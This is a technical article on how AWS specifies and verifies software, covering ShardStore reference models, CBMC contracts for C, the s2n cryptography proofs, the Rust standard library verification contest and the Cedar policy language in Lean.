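The service needs no extra instrumentation if its logs already contain the data the monitors use. If the log left out the amount paid, `BalanceIsRight` could not add up the payments. The sorting also depends on timestamps, so two servers whose clocks differ could produce a false alarm or hide a real fault. PObserve examines only what the service actually did. The team can reuse monitors it has already written, which Brooker and Desai think makes the investment in a specification much more valuable.

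AWS's developers have since also tried to reduce the amount of writing P requires. P's project page, *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*, now offers PeasyAI, which generates state machines, specifications and test drivers from a design document.

### A hash map as the specification of a storage system

ShardStore is the program that stores customers' data on S3's disks. Its engineers were continually changing its code, more than 40,000 lines of Rust, so a separate model would soon have been out of date. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how ShardStore was specified with reference models that are kept in the same code base.

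The index of ShardStore records where on the disk each piece of data lies. To make this fast, the engineers used a log-structured merge tree, which collects changes in memory, writes them to disk in batches and later merges the batches. But a caller sees only a table of keys and values. The reference model of the index is therefore an ordinary hash map, which offers the same operations and contains none of the machinery. A test applies the same random operations to both, roughly as follows:

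```
for op in operations {
    match op {
        Put(key, value) => { store.put(key, value); model.put(key, value); }
        Get(key)        => { assert_eq!(store.get(key), model.get(key)); }
        Reclaim         => { store.reclaim(); }
    }
    assert!(same_contents(&store, &model));
}
```

`Reclaim` frees disk space by moving live data elsewhere and discarding the rest. The model does nothing at this step, because reclaiming space should not change what a caller can read. If the real store loses a key while doing this, the comparison at the end of the loop fails. The test simulates only the disk and runs the production code for everything above it.

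Most purely random tests would be of little use, because a random key in a `Get` would almost never match one in the store. The engineers made the generator favour keys that it had already stored, and sizes close to that of a disk page, where bugs are common. They also tried imitating real customer traffic patterns, but this had no effect.

When a test fails, a tool removes operations and shrinks values as long as the test still fails. One failing sequence began with 61 operations, including nine crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 KiB. The tool reduced it to six operations, including one crash and two writes totalling two bytes. The fault was in the reference model, which had not been updated correctly for a crash during reclamation.

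### Crashes and threads

A crash can lose recent writes that the reference model, an in-memory hash map, still holds, so crashes need a weaker rule than exact agreement. Every ShardStore write returns an object that the caller can check to see whether the data has safely reached the disk. Bornholt and colleagues use this object to define two properties. First, if a write was reported as safe before a crash, its data must be readable afterwards, unless a later safe write replaced it. Second, after a clean shutdown, every write must be reported as safe. Without the second property, a store could satisfy the first by never reporting any write as safe. The tests insert crashes at random points and vary which in-memory data reached the disk before the crash.

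One of the bugs they found required an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore writes data in chunks, each of which begins with a two-byte marker and a random identifier and ends with the same identifier. The closing identifier can spill onto a second disk page, and a crash can lose that page. The store may later write a new chunk there, beginning with the marker. If the lost bytes of the old identifier happened to equal the marker, the old chunk looks complete again. The reclaiming task then accepts the old chunk and skips the new one that overlaps it, so the new chunk is lost even though the store had reported it as safe. A developer found this bug on their own machine before submitting the change for review.

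These tests run one operation at a time. To test code that uses multiple threads, the engineers wrote separate tests by hand and ran them under tools that control which thread runs next. One, Loom, tries every order in which the threads can run, but only for small pieces of code. The larger tests can involve a million steps or more, so the team built Shuttle, which samples orders at random.

Loom caught a bug in how two background tasks interacted. One task had written a new piece of the index to disk but had not yet recorded its location. The other task, which was reclaiming space, deleted the piece because nothing referred to it. The first task then recorded a location that no longer held the data. The team fixed the bug by locking that area of the disk until the first task had recorded the location. The team found no effective automated way to check crashes and threads together, so it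 left that combination out of its checks.

The paper lists 16 issues that the checks stopped before they reached production:

| Kind | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results without crashes or competing threads | 5 | Data could be lost if a disk left service and later returned |
| Crash consistency | 5 | Reclamation could lose a chunk after a crash |
| Concurrency | 6 | Two background tasks could race and lose recent index entries |

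Two of the 16 issues were errors in the reference models. In one, a model could reuse a location identifier that other code assumed was unique. The count excludes bugs that developers caught on their own machines, for which Bornholt and colleagues have only anecdotes. Not every issue would have led to the loss of customer data, since S3 keeps copies on several machines. But when a machine loses its contents, the others have to send large amounts of data to rebuild it.

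The checks also missed a bug that a human reviewer found. An engineer had added a cache, and every test made the cache so large that the code for handling cache misses hardly ever ran. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug. The team now measures which parts of the code its tests reach.

### From three specialists to the whole team

The reference models take up 450 lines, about 1 percent of the 44,048 lines of production code. Their small size helps anyone who has to read the specification, but they leave out the rules for crashes and threads, which are in another 8,422 lines of test code. Models and tests together are 20 percent the size of the production code. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* reports "only about 13% more code on top of the implementation", which seems to be the paper's figure for the models and tests' share of the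 entire code base, ordinary tests included.

Two formal methods experts worked on the models and tests full time for nine months, and a third joined them for three, for a total of 21 months of specialist work. They began with models in Alloy, in Spin's input language and in Python, and imagined building tools to compare the Rust code with them. After talking with the service engineers who would maintain the models, they switched to writing them in Rust. Rust was less expressive and had no built-in model checker, but the engineers already knew it and could review changes to the code and the specification together.

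Engineers also use the models as stand-ins in ordinary unit tests. An engineer testing the layer above the index, for instance, can use the hash map in place of the real index. If a new feature changes how a component behaves, the engineer often has to extend the model for those tests to work, so even people with no particular interest in formal methods have a practical reason to keep the specification up to date.

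The specialists handed the work over gradually. They modelled one component, added the model to the code base and started training engineers while working on the next. After seeing the bugs found in the first component, the engineers asked for the checks to block releases, and some began to write models for their own components.

None of the ShardStore engineers had prior experience with formal methods. By the time of the paper, non-experts had last edited 18 percent of the lines in the test code. Three engineers had each written more than 100 lines, and four had written new concurrency tests. According to the slides for the conference talk by Bornholt and colleagues, a third of the engineers had written models or checks.

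The paper calls the 18 percent a crude measure. The figure credits whoever last edited a line, so an engineer who renames a variable gets credit for a specialist's work. Even at face value, it means specialists had last edited more than four fifths of the test code. Better evidence of a handover is that service engineers made almost all the updates to the reference models after specialists wrote the first version. This shows that the engineers could maintain and extend a specification in the programming language they already used once someone else had chosen the main properties and built the tools, but not that they could have started one.

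### What S3 has specified since

In 2021 AWS was still introducing ShardStore gradually. James Bornholt said in the talk with Markle that by the end of 2025 it ran on all of S3's hard drives. At the same conference George Lewis of S3 described a newer system, HiFi, which applies model-based testing to the interface customers use. Kazuya's transcript of this second *AWS re:Invent 2025* talk is also machine-generated.

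HiFi's model is also little more than an in-memory key-value store, but S3's interface is difficult to specify. A request to store an object can carry dozens of optional headers, such as those for encryption, caching and access rights. The specification has to define what happens when two of them conflict, and which error S3 returns first when several are malformed. S3 also has three separate implementations of much the same interface, and customers expect them to behave the same way.

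One component of HiFi generates requests that cover the combinations of options, and sequences of calls that customers make. Another runs them against both the model and the service, and any difference between the two can stop a release.

Lewis advised engineers who write such a model to study the service's logs as well as its documentation. If customers already do something, he said, "it is part of your specification even if it's not written down". In a sense, past customers and programmers therefore help write the specification. This makes sense for an interface that other companies' software depends on, because correcting an old oddity could break that software. But when the model and the service disagree, an engineer may edit the model to match the logs, and HiFi will from then on protect that behaviour, including any part of it that began as a bug.

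The S3 team also runs HiFi in a few production regions and plans to extend it to all of them, because a service that S3 depends on may change after the release. In Lewis's example, an outside system starts returning a bad-request error instead of a missing-authorization error, and S3 passes the wrong error on to its customers.

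## Contracts for C, cryptographic and Rust libraries

AWS also specifies code on a much smaller scale than S3, writing contracts for single functions in libraries that its services and its customers' programs both use. Verification specialists and developers shared the work of writing contracts for C code, while specialists did nearly all of it for cryptography. For Rust's standard library, AWS invites outsiders to write contracts and offers rewards.

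### A contract and its harness in C

A C program can write past the end of a block of memory or follow an invalid pointer, and security groups routinely rank such mistakes among the most serious. In *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020) describe four years of work at AWS on proving that C code is free of them. Their main example is AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that other AWS libraries rely on. They used CBMC, a model checker that works directly on C code, so nobody has to write a separate model or keep it in step with the program.

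Suppose a function appends one byte to a buffer. In the team's style, it could look like this:

```c
bool buffer_is_valid(const struct buffer *b) {
    return b != NULL
        && b->len <= b->capacity
        && (b->capacity == 0 || IS_WRITABLE(b->data, b->capacity));
}

bool buffer_append(struct buffer *b, uint8_t byte) {
    PRECONDITION(buffer_is_valid(b));
    bool has_room = b->len < b->capacity;
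    if (has_room) {
        b->data[b->len] = byte;
        b->len = b->len + 1;
    }
    POSTCONDITION(buffer_is_valid(b));
    return has_room;
}
```

Here `capacity` is the number of bytes set aside for the buffer and `len` is the number in use. The lines marked `PRECONDITION` and `POSTCONDITION` are the contract. They are ordinary C assertions, so tests and debugging builds check them while the program runs. To prove the contract for all inputs, the author adds a harness, which resembles a unit test:

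```c
void buffer_append_harness() {
    struct buffer b;              /* any values at all */
    uint8_t byte;
    assume(b.capacity <= MAX_CAPACITY);
    b.data = malloc(b.capacity);
    assume(buffer_is_valid(&b));
    size_t old_len = b.len;

    if (buffer_append(&b, byte)) {
        assert(b.len == old_len + 1);
        assert(b.data[old_len] == byte);
    }
}
```

The harness does not fix the buffer's contents as a unit test would, and `assume` excludes only buffers that are too large or break the precondition. CBMC translates the harness and the function into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when an assertion or a memory access can fail, and a solver then searches for a solution. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<` in the line that checks for room, the solver would find a case where the buffer is full and the function writes one byte past its end.

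If the formula has no solution, the proof covers every buffer up to the maximum capacity. Functions with loops need such a limit because CBMC copies the loop body a fixed number of times and reports an error if the loop could run more times than that.

A function that did nothing and returned true would still satisfy this contract, since the buffer would remain valid. Only the two assertions in the harness rule out such a function. Chong and colleagues mainly wanted to prove memory safety and the absence of a few other faults, such as division by zero. They did not try to prove that every function computes the right result.

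### Who wrote the C specifications

One full-time verification engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 functions in 24 weeks. Even if both interns worked full time throughout, that is about two working days per function, including the shared helper code. The average harness had 20 lines. A standard harness pattern helped newcomers. One new team member proved 1,500 lines of an embedded operating system in a month, whereas two years earlier an expert had needed two months for 700 lines of firmware.

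The library had no specification, so the team had to work out what its developers had meant. For each data structure, the engineers began with the simplest definition of "valid" they could think of and refined it until the developers accepted it and all the tests passed. Some developers felt strongly that the data pointer of an empty list could hold anything, and others that it must be null. They argued about this at length, and having to write a single validity function helped them agree.

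A proof is of little use if real callers break its preconditions. Since the contracts are also assertions, the library's own tests check them, as do the tests of projects that use the library. The team found inconsistent test cases in another AWS library this way.

The verification team found 83 issues in C Common, 57 of them possible uses of a null pointer. Chong and colleagues rated 50 as low in severity and only two as high. Both high-severity issues were integer overflows. On a 32-bit machine, a list of 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes each needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the multiplication wraps around and gives 4. A program that allocates this amount has room for only one of the billion items. The team wrote the fixes as well as the reports, and the developers accepted all of them, half within five days.

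The developers had added 89 contracts to their own code by August 2019. At first they asked the verification team to help with specifications for new features, but they increasingly wrote them alone. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 developers in three AWS teams had written over 800 memory-safety proofs. This is stronger evidence than the ShardStore figures that ordinary programmers can write specifications, because these developers wrote new proofs rather than only maintaining a specialist's. But memory safety means the same thing for every function, so a developer who proves it has to specify which inputs are valid but not what the function is supposed to do.

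### Cryptography transcribed from standards

A cryptographic function must compute exactly the result its standard prescribes, or machines that use it cannot communicate with others. Amazon therefore wanted more than memory safety for s2n, its implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. It hired Galois to prove the library correct, as Joey Dodds recounts in *Verifying Amazon's s2n Library*. The library had about 6,000 lines of code, compared with the 70,000 that the older OpenSSL library devoted to TLS.

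Galois began with two components, one of which was HMAC. A sender uses HMAC to attach a code to a message, and a recipient who shares the secret key can check from the code that nobody altered the message. A United States government standard defines it in one line:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of bits. K₀ is the key K adjusted to a fixed length, opad and ipad are constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Galois copied this formula almost symbol for symbol into Cryptol, a specification language for cryptography, so a cryptographer can compare the two. According to *Proving Amazon's s2n Correct*, the work made it possible to reason about three lines of Cryptol instead of 103 lines of code.

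Connecting the formula to the code took more work than copying it. The standard assumes that the whole message is available at once, but s2n receives messages in pieces. The specialists proceeded in three steps:

1. They used the proof assistant Coq to show that the Cryptol formula has the security property that other researchers had proved for HMAC. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish the codes from random bits.
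2. They wrote a second, more detailed Cryptol specification that accepts a message in pieces, and proved that it gives the same result however the message is split.
3. They used SAW, a tool made by Galois, to check that the C functions match the second specification.

The first step tests the specification itself, which a proof about the code cannot do. The third step covers six hash functions, with three key lengths and six message lengths for each, and assumes that the hash function code is correct, so it is not a complete proof.

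Verifying HMAC and the random-bit generator each took roughly three months of engineering. The specialists knew the tools at the start but not the algorithms or the C code. After they connected the proofs to s2n's automatic build in November 2016, the proofs ran 956 times within about a year and needed three manual updates. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, say that Galois's proofs need careful design at the start but can often be rerun automatically after the code changes.

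Work on the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a TLS connection, took eight months, partly because the specialists had to extend their tools. They translated the standard's prose documents into Cryptol by hand, with the relevant excerpts alongside. They had to choose what to include, and kept the order of messages but left out most of their contents. Because s2n supports only part of the standard, they proved only that the standard allows every sequence of messages s2n can produce. The work exposed a bug in s2n's handling of the handshake.

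*Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng 2024) describes how AWS and Galois later applied similar methods to AWS-LC, AWS's general-purpose cryptographic library. Galois's own repository holds the Cryptol specifications for the C and Intel code, according to AWS's project page. The standards already defined what the code should compute, so the library's developers had much less to contribute to the specifications than the developers of C Common did, and an outside contractor could write them.

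### An arithmetic identity as a specification

RSA and many other encryption methods spend much of their time on arithmetic with very large integers. AWS keeps fast routines for this in s2n-bignum, a library of hand-tuned machine code. Each routine comes with a proof in HOL Light, whose creator, John Harrison, works on the library. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* gives the specification of a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. In words, it amounts to this:

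```
before:      the routine's machine code is in memory, ready to run
             the 4 words at address x hold the number a
             the 4 words at address y hold the number b
after:       the 8 words at address z hold a × b
may change:  those 8 words, and the registers and flags
             that a C function is free to overwrite
```

The last part excludes a routine that stores the right product but damages other data. The first line ties the proof to the bytes that the processor executes, so nobody has to trust a compiler. In the proof, HOL Light runs the instructions on the symbols a and b instead of particular numbers. This leaves a purely mathematical statement, which a specialist proves with the tool's help.

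In slides from 2024, AWS lists the proofs' remaining assumptions: the model of the processor matches real chips, HOL Light is sound, and the specification is correct. A reader can easily judge whether the specification is correct when its main line is a × b. The proofs don't cover timing, although an attacker can sometimes learn a key by measuring how long a calculation takes. AWS's engineers guard against this with strict coding rules and separate checks.

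They used the library to speed up RSA on Graviton2, a processor that Amazon designed. Its throughput for multiplication is about a tenth of that for addition, so the engineers looked for ways to multiply less often. The Karatsuba algorithm splits each number into a high and a low half, a = a₁B + a₀ and b = b₁B + b₀, where B is a power of two. The product is then

a × b = a₁b₁B² + (a₁b₀ + a₀b₁)B + a₀b₀

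Computing this directly takes four multiplications of half-length numbers. Because the middle bracket equals (a₁ + a₀)(b₁ + b₀) − a₁b₁ − a₀b₀, three multiplications and some fast additions are enough. The engineers also moved part of the work to the chip's vector unit, which runs in parallel, and rewrote a table lookup. With 2,048-bit keys, RSA signatures per second rose from 299 to 541. The gain ranged from 33 percent for 3,072-bit keys to 94 percent for 4,096-bit keys.

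The routines became much harder to understand, but their specification was still a × b. AWS could therefore deploy code that reviewers might never have trusted. A program called SLOTHY had reordered the instructions to produce an even faster version, but the engineers left it out of AWS-LC at first because they found it hard to verify. The *s2n-bignum* project page now lists SLOTHY among the library's tuning methods.

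Some additions to the library need longer specifications. AES-XTS, an encryption method that Amazon's specialists have since specified and verified in HOL Light, has to handle inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, with special rules for an incomplete last block. In slides for a 2025 talk, Harrison wrote that in this field "at least we have precise specifications", then added "more or less". Even a specialist with a standard to copy has to learn the field first. In the same slides, Harrison described starting out largely ignorant of the subject and finding that much of the knowledge was folklore missing from textbooks.

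### Rewards for Rust contracts

The Rust compiler rules out most memory errors, but a programmer can mark code as `unsafe` to do things that the compiler cannot check. Of the about 34,000 functions in Rust's standard library, about 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 have a safe interface but use unsafe code inside. The conditions for using such code safely usually appear only in comments. In November 2024 AWS and the Rust Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language, opened a public contest to prove that this code is safe.

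A typical contract turns a comment into a line of Rust. This simplified example adds two small integers without checking that the sum fits:

```rust
#[kani::requires(a.checked_add(b).is_some())]
unsafe fn add_fast(a: i8, b: i8) -> i8 {
    a.unchecked_add(b)
}

#[kani::proof_for_contract(add_fast)]
fn check_add_fast() {
    unsafe { add_fast(kani::any(), kani::any()); }
}
```

An `i8` holds numbers from −128 to 127, so the precondition excludes 100 + 100. Kani, AWS's model checker for Rust, tries all the remaining pairs. It uses CBMC internally, and its harnesses follow the same pattern as those for C. AWS also uses Kani on its own Rust code. *Kani* (2026) lists 34 harnesses for Firecracker, which runs the virtual machines behind AWS Lambda.

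Each challenge in the contest names the functions to verify and the faults to exclude. Le Blanc and Lam (2025), in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort*, counted 27 challenges by October 2025, with rewards of 5,000 to 25,000 dollars where the committee had set one. Participants had solved nine:

| Solved by | Part of the library | Method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams at Carnegie Mellon University | Pointer arithmetic, non-null pointers, numeric types | Kani | Not yet set |
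| Bart Jacobs, KU Leuven | Linked lists | VeriFast | $5,000 |
| Bart Jacobs, KU Leuven | The memory behind growable arrays | VeriFast | $10,000 |
| Le Blanc and Lam, University of Waterloo | Reinterpreting a value as another type | Kani | $10,000 |
| The company Cryspen | Vector instructions | Random testing | $20,000 |
| Samuel Thomas and Cole Vick | Time durations | Kani | Not yet set |
| Shoyu Vanilla | Conversions between number types | Kani | Not yet set |

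By March 2026 the organizers had published 29 challenges and received more than 450 code submissions, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026). At least 21 of the contributors came from outside the project. The organizers planned to announce more winners at RustConf in September 2026.

These outsiders wrote the contracts, but they had little say over which properties to prove. AWS had proposed 24 of the first 27 challenges, and its staff did almost all the reviewing. Under the rules, reviewers must check that a contract includes the safety conditions in the library's documentation. Le Blanc and Lam explain that the contest concentrates on safety because the Rust project lists everything that counts as undefined behaviour, while there is no consensus on what a full specification of the library should cover.

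Some documented conditions are hard to translate into contracts. One function must be given a pointer that another specific function returned earlier, and testing the pointer's value cannot show where it came from. Linked lists can have any length and their nodes point to one another, so Jacobs used a richer logic in which a contract can specify that each node belongs to exactly one place in the list. Jacobs, the outsider in this case, is a verification specialist and one of the creators of VeriFast, the tool that checks such contracts.

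### What the Rust contest produced

In the first sixteen months after the launch, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with contracts, and more than 50 VeriFast proofs. Growth in hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025, after less than a year. The Kani team responded with Autoharness, which generates harnesses for functions automatically. It produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed.

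Only 295 of those 11,970 functions had a contract. For the rest, Kani checked every possible input for a built-in list of faults, such as reading outside a block of memory. Passing is valuable evidence for a safe function, which should tolerate any input, but it is harder to interpret for the 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract. They may be harmless, or their danger may lie in something Kani doesn't check, such as two pointers that improperly share the same memory. Cook and colleagues count 989 functions verified against contracts, about 3 percent of the library. They also tried using a language model to turn safety comments into contracts, but people still had to review the results, and the team has not yet measured the quality of those contracts.

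The effort has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests. Le Blanc and Lam suggest another possible reason: people who set out to prove code correct may be less likely to find bugs in it. Contributors did find wrong safety comments, wrong documentation and functions that lacked the `unsafe` mark. Cryspen's random tests of vector instructions also exposed incorrect results. Rust's designers accepted the contracts as an experimental language feature.

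### Why libraries are easier to specify than services

A library function usually takes a few inputs, returns, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so an author can describe it by comparing the program's state before and after the call. The multiplication routine in s2n-bignum, for example, takes three addresses. A request to S3, by contrast, can carry dozens of optional headers, and a property such as "no committed data is lost" concerns many machines and every failure that might occur between two requests.

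A library's required behavior also changes slowly. NIST, the US agency that issues the HMAC standard, had revised it only once between 2002 and Galois's work on s2n, and the revision did not change what the function computes. In that time, a team can rewrite the code for speed many times and keep the same specification. The effort is also easier to justify. Galois's *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (2023) points out that a small number of libraries cover nearly all use of cryptography. Three months of a specialist's time can therefore benefit millions of users.

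Whether a standard exists matters most. Without one, even a small library raised the same questions that make services hard to specify. The developers of C Common disagreed about an empty list, and the Rust contest covered only safety because nobody had agreed on anything beyond it.

Concurrency also removes much of the advantage. Chong and colleagues left out the concurrent parts of C Common because their tools could not handle them. Two of the Rust challenges concern data shared between threads, and neither had an accepted solution by March 2026.

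## Cedar: the semantics of a policy language in Lean

Cedar is a small language for stating who may do what in an application. AWS made it public in 2023, and two AWS services, Amazon Verified Permissions and AWS Verified Access, use it to control access to customers' applications. The specialists who verified AWS's cryptography could copy a published standard. Cedar had no such standard, but the people who specified it had also designed it, so they could decide for themselves what a policy should mean. In other ways Cedar is as easy to specify as a library function, because a decision depends only on the request, the policies and some data about users and resources, and policies cannot contain loops.

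### One permit rule and one forbid rule

Developers keep their Cedar policies apart from the application's code. When a user tries to do something sensitive, the application asks Cedar's engine whether to allow it. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* takes as its example a service that stores documents in folders. Two policies for it could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource)
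when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"edit", resource)
when { resource in Folder::"Trash" };
```

The principal is the user and the resource is the document. The first policy lets owners do anything with their own documents. The second stops everyone from editing a document in the Trash folder or any of its subfolders. A request satisfies a policy if everything the policy requires is true of that request. The authorizer, the part of the engine that makes the final decision, allows a request if it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy:

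| Request | Satisfies the permit? | Satisfies the forbid? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana edits her draft | yes | no | allow |
| Ben edits Ana's draft | no | no | deny |
| Ana edits her old report in Trash | yes | yes | deny |
| Ana reads her old report in Trash | yes | no | allow |

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, print the definition of the authorizer in Lean. Slightly simplified, it amounts to this:

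```lean
def decision (r : Request) (es : Entities) (ps : Policies) :=
  let forbids := ps.filter (fun p => p.effect = forbid ∧ satisfied p r es)
  let permits := ps.filter (fun p => p.effect = permit ∧ satisfied p r es)
  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then allow else deny
```

The most important property of the authorizer is that a forbid always wins. If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the authorizer denies it, whatever the permit policies allow. For every request r, every set E of data about users and resources, and every set P of policies:

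(∃ p ∈ P : effect(p) = forbid ∧ satisfied(p, r, E)) → decision(r, E, P) = deny

If such a policy p exists, the list `forbids` is not empty, so the condition after `if` is false and the result is `deny`. The Lean proof takes three steps.

The guarantee depends on what counts as satisfied. Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes an error. Suppose a forbid rule protects locked documents, but its author types `resource.lokced` instead of `resource.locked`. The rule then fails with an error whenever Cedar evaluates that condition, so no request satisfies it. Owners can then edit their locked documents, even though the theorem still holds.

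Cedar's validator is designed to catch such mistakes by checking policies against a schema, which describes the application's data. Disselkoen and colleagues proved the validator sound, meaning that evaluating a policy it accepts never causes a type error, such as a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist. Other errors remain possible, for example when a sum is too large to store. In *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, who also works at AWS, mentions a later tool that can prove that a given policy never causes an error.

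### What the theorems would still allow

Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* shows why proving one property is not enough. It describes a faulty authorizer that denies a request if a forbid policy applies and allows it otherwise. Forbid policies still override permit policies in this version, but Ben can now edit Ana's draft because no policy forbids it. The fault appears only when someone tries to prove a second property, that every allowed request satisfies some permit policy.

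Disselkoen and colleagues list several more properties. The decision does not change if policies are reordered or duplicated, or if the engine skips policies that cannot apply to the request, which it does for speed. The validator is sound, and every function terminates. But all of these properties would still hold if the authorizer denied every request or the validator rejected every policy.

The Lean model rules out both, because it is a program that gives a definite answer for every input. The model therefore defines what Cedar does, more than the theorems do. The theorems mainly help the team check that the model behaves sensibly. Since the model has this role, it is important that people can read it, and Disselkoen and colleagues made readability one of their two goals. The other was to cover nearly the whole language, so that the proofs would apply to Cedar itself and not to a simplified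 version.

### The authors and their training

Cedar began with AWS research scientists who wanted a policy system they could reason about mathematically, according to the AWS engineer Phil Estes in The Stack's *Cedar the access control building block that's perfectly timed for AI agents*. Emina Torlak leads its design and development. She wrote a master's thesis at MIT on Alloy, the language Zave used to find the flaws in Chord, and a doctoral thesis on a solver for large specifications. She then taught program verification at the University of Washington, where her doctoral students included James Bornholt, who later worked on ShardStore.

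Kesha Hietala, who presented the early work on Cedar, had just finished a doctorate at the University of Maryland. As part of the dissertation, Hietala built a verified optimizer for quantum programs in the proof assistant Coq, according to Hietala's *About me*. Hietala's adviser, Michael Hicks, also worked on Cedar. Bhakti Shah, a student at the University of Chicago, worked at AWS on the first Lean version, with Torlak as adviser.

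At least the leading authors were therefore verification specialists. They had built the system themselves, so they didn't have to learn it from anyone else. Imperial College London's talk announcement, *Cedar*, says that the core development team itself proves the properties. There was no handover to service engineers like the one at ShardStore, so Cedar is weak evidence about whether such engineers could write a specification like this. The Lean project's website cites Cedar as a sign that Lean is accessible to software engineers, but AWS's own post warns of a "steep learning curve".

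### From Dafny to Lean

The team first specified Cedar in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove the programmer's claims automatically. That version had about 2,800 lines of specification and 2,700 lines of proof (Hietala 2023, *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language*). Dafny handled simple properties very well. For example, the verifier proved that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy once the property was stated, with no further help.

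The soundness of the validator was harder to prove. The proof has to cover every kind of expression in the language, and Dafny's automatic proof search became unreliable. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, explains that small changes to the model, Dafny or its solver could make proofs that had worked before time out. In October 2023 the team accepted Cedar's 2023 proposal to port the formalization to Lean, where people write the proofs in more detail. The team retired the Dafny version in March 2024.

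The validator proofs grew from 3,110 lines in Dafny to 4,686 in Lean, but the time to check all the proofs fell from 519 seconds to 185. The model shrank from 2,896 lines to 1,729, though Lean does not account for the whole reduction because the team also simplified the validator's rules during the move. AWS used Dafny for the new engine for its older policy language, as Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025), so the move to Lean does not show that Dafny is unsuitable for industrial work.

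AWS reports that building the Lean model and proofs took six months. The soundness proof, by far the largest, took 18 person-days. Disselkoen and colleagues give these sizes, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
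| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The Rust production code is about nine times the size of the Lean model, or about seven times without the parser, which nobody modelled. The model also leaves out the production code's optimizations and helpful error messages. A person who wants to judge the specification has to read the 1,673 lines of model and the theorem statements, but not the 5,714 lines of proof, because Lean checks those.

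### Why the product is not the model

The Lean model is executable and runs slightly faster than the Rust code, at about 5 microseconds per test against 7, so the team could in principle have used it as the product. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because Lean compiles to C, and an engineer investigating a failure might have to trace it through the generated C back to the Lean source. C also doesn't protect against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. Few developers know Lean, and it lacks many libraries that a product needs.

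They also considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, and the engineers would have had to write in an unnatural style. Instead, they use what they call verification-guided development, in which they prove properties of the Lean model and compare the model with the Rust code through differential random testing. This gives weaker assurance than a proof about the Rust code itself, but the engineers can write ordinary Rust.

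Each day, the tests run for six hours on each of several targets. Each input consists of a request, some data and a policy. As with ShardStore, purely random inputs would mostly be wasted. In Cedar's case, this is because a random policy would mention groups and attributes that don't exist in the random data. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that refer to the data.

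Even then, many of the inputs from one generator only exercised error handling, although its inputs eventually covered every line of the code under test. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions generated were just `true` or `false`. The team added another generator that builds a wider variety of expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7 percent.

The Lean model made the comparisons much faster. Shah measured about 4 microseconds per request, compared with more than 3,300 for the Dafny version. Despite the speedup, the published number of tests has stayed about the same. Amazon Science reported on the order of 100 million a night in 2023, when the model was still in Dafny, and de Moura gave a similar figure in April 2026.

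AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar unless its model, proofs and tests are up to date. This rule prevents the product from drifting away from the specification. AWS had considered such drift a weakness of its TLA+ models. The rule also requires anyone who adds a feature to the language to get it specified.

### Bugs found and missed

The team found four bugs, all in the validator, while writing the model and trying to prove it correct. Testing found 21 more. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Companies seldom publish such lists.

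| How the team found them, or didn't | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the model and its proofs | 4 | The validator ran forever on some inputs |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The two computed the length of a string differently |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |
| Missed by testing | 9 | The Rust code implemented `in` incorrectly |

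The third row covers properties that need no model, or that nobody had yet proved. For example, printing a policy as text and reading it back should produce the same policy. Checking this exposed six bugs in the parser and the printing code.

The validator that ran forever appears in both the first row and the last. Lean normally accepts a recursive function, one that calls itself, only with a proof that the calls eventually end. Disselkoen and colleagues found the bug while constructing such a proof. They don't describe the faulty function, but a schema makes this kind of mistake easy. Suppose the schema says that a team may belong to another team, and a function collects every type of group that a user could belong to. It goes from user to team, then from team to team, and never stops unless it tracks the types it has already visited. Proving that the function finishes requires naming something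 that shrinks with each call, and nothing shrinks if the function doesn't track those types.

Daily testing never found this bug because the generators were extremely unlikely to produce an input that triggered it. Hietala's slides from May 2023 already list a validator that failed to terminate, so the team probably found the bug while it was still using Dafny. Dafny also requires proofs of termination, so the discovery was probably due to that requirement rather than to Lean in particular.

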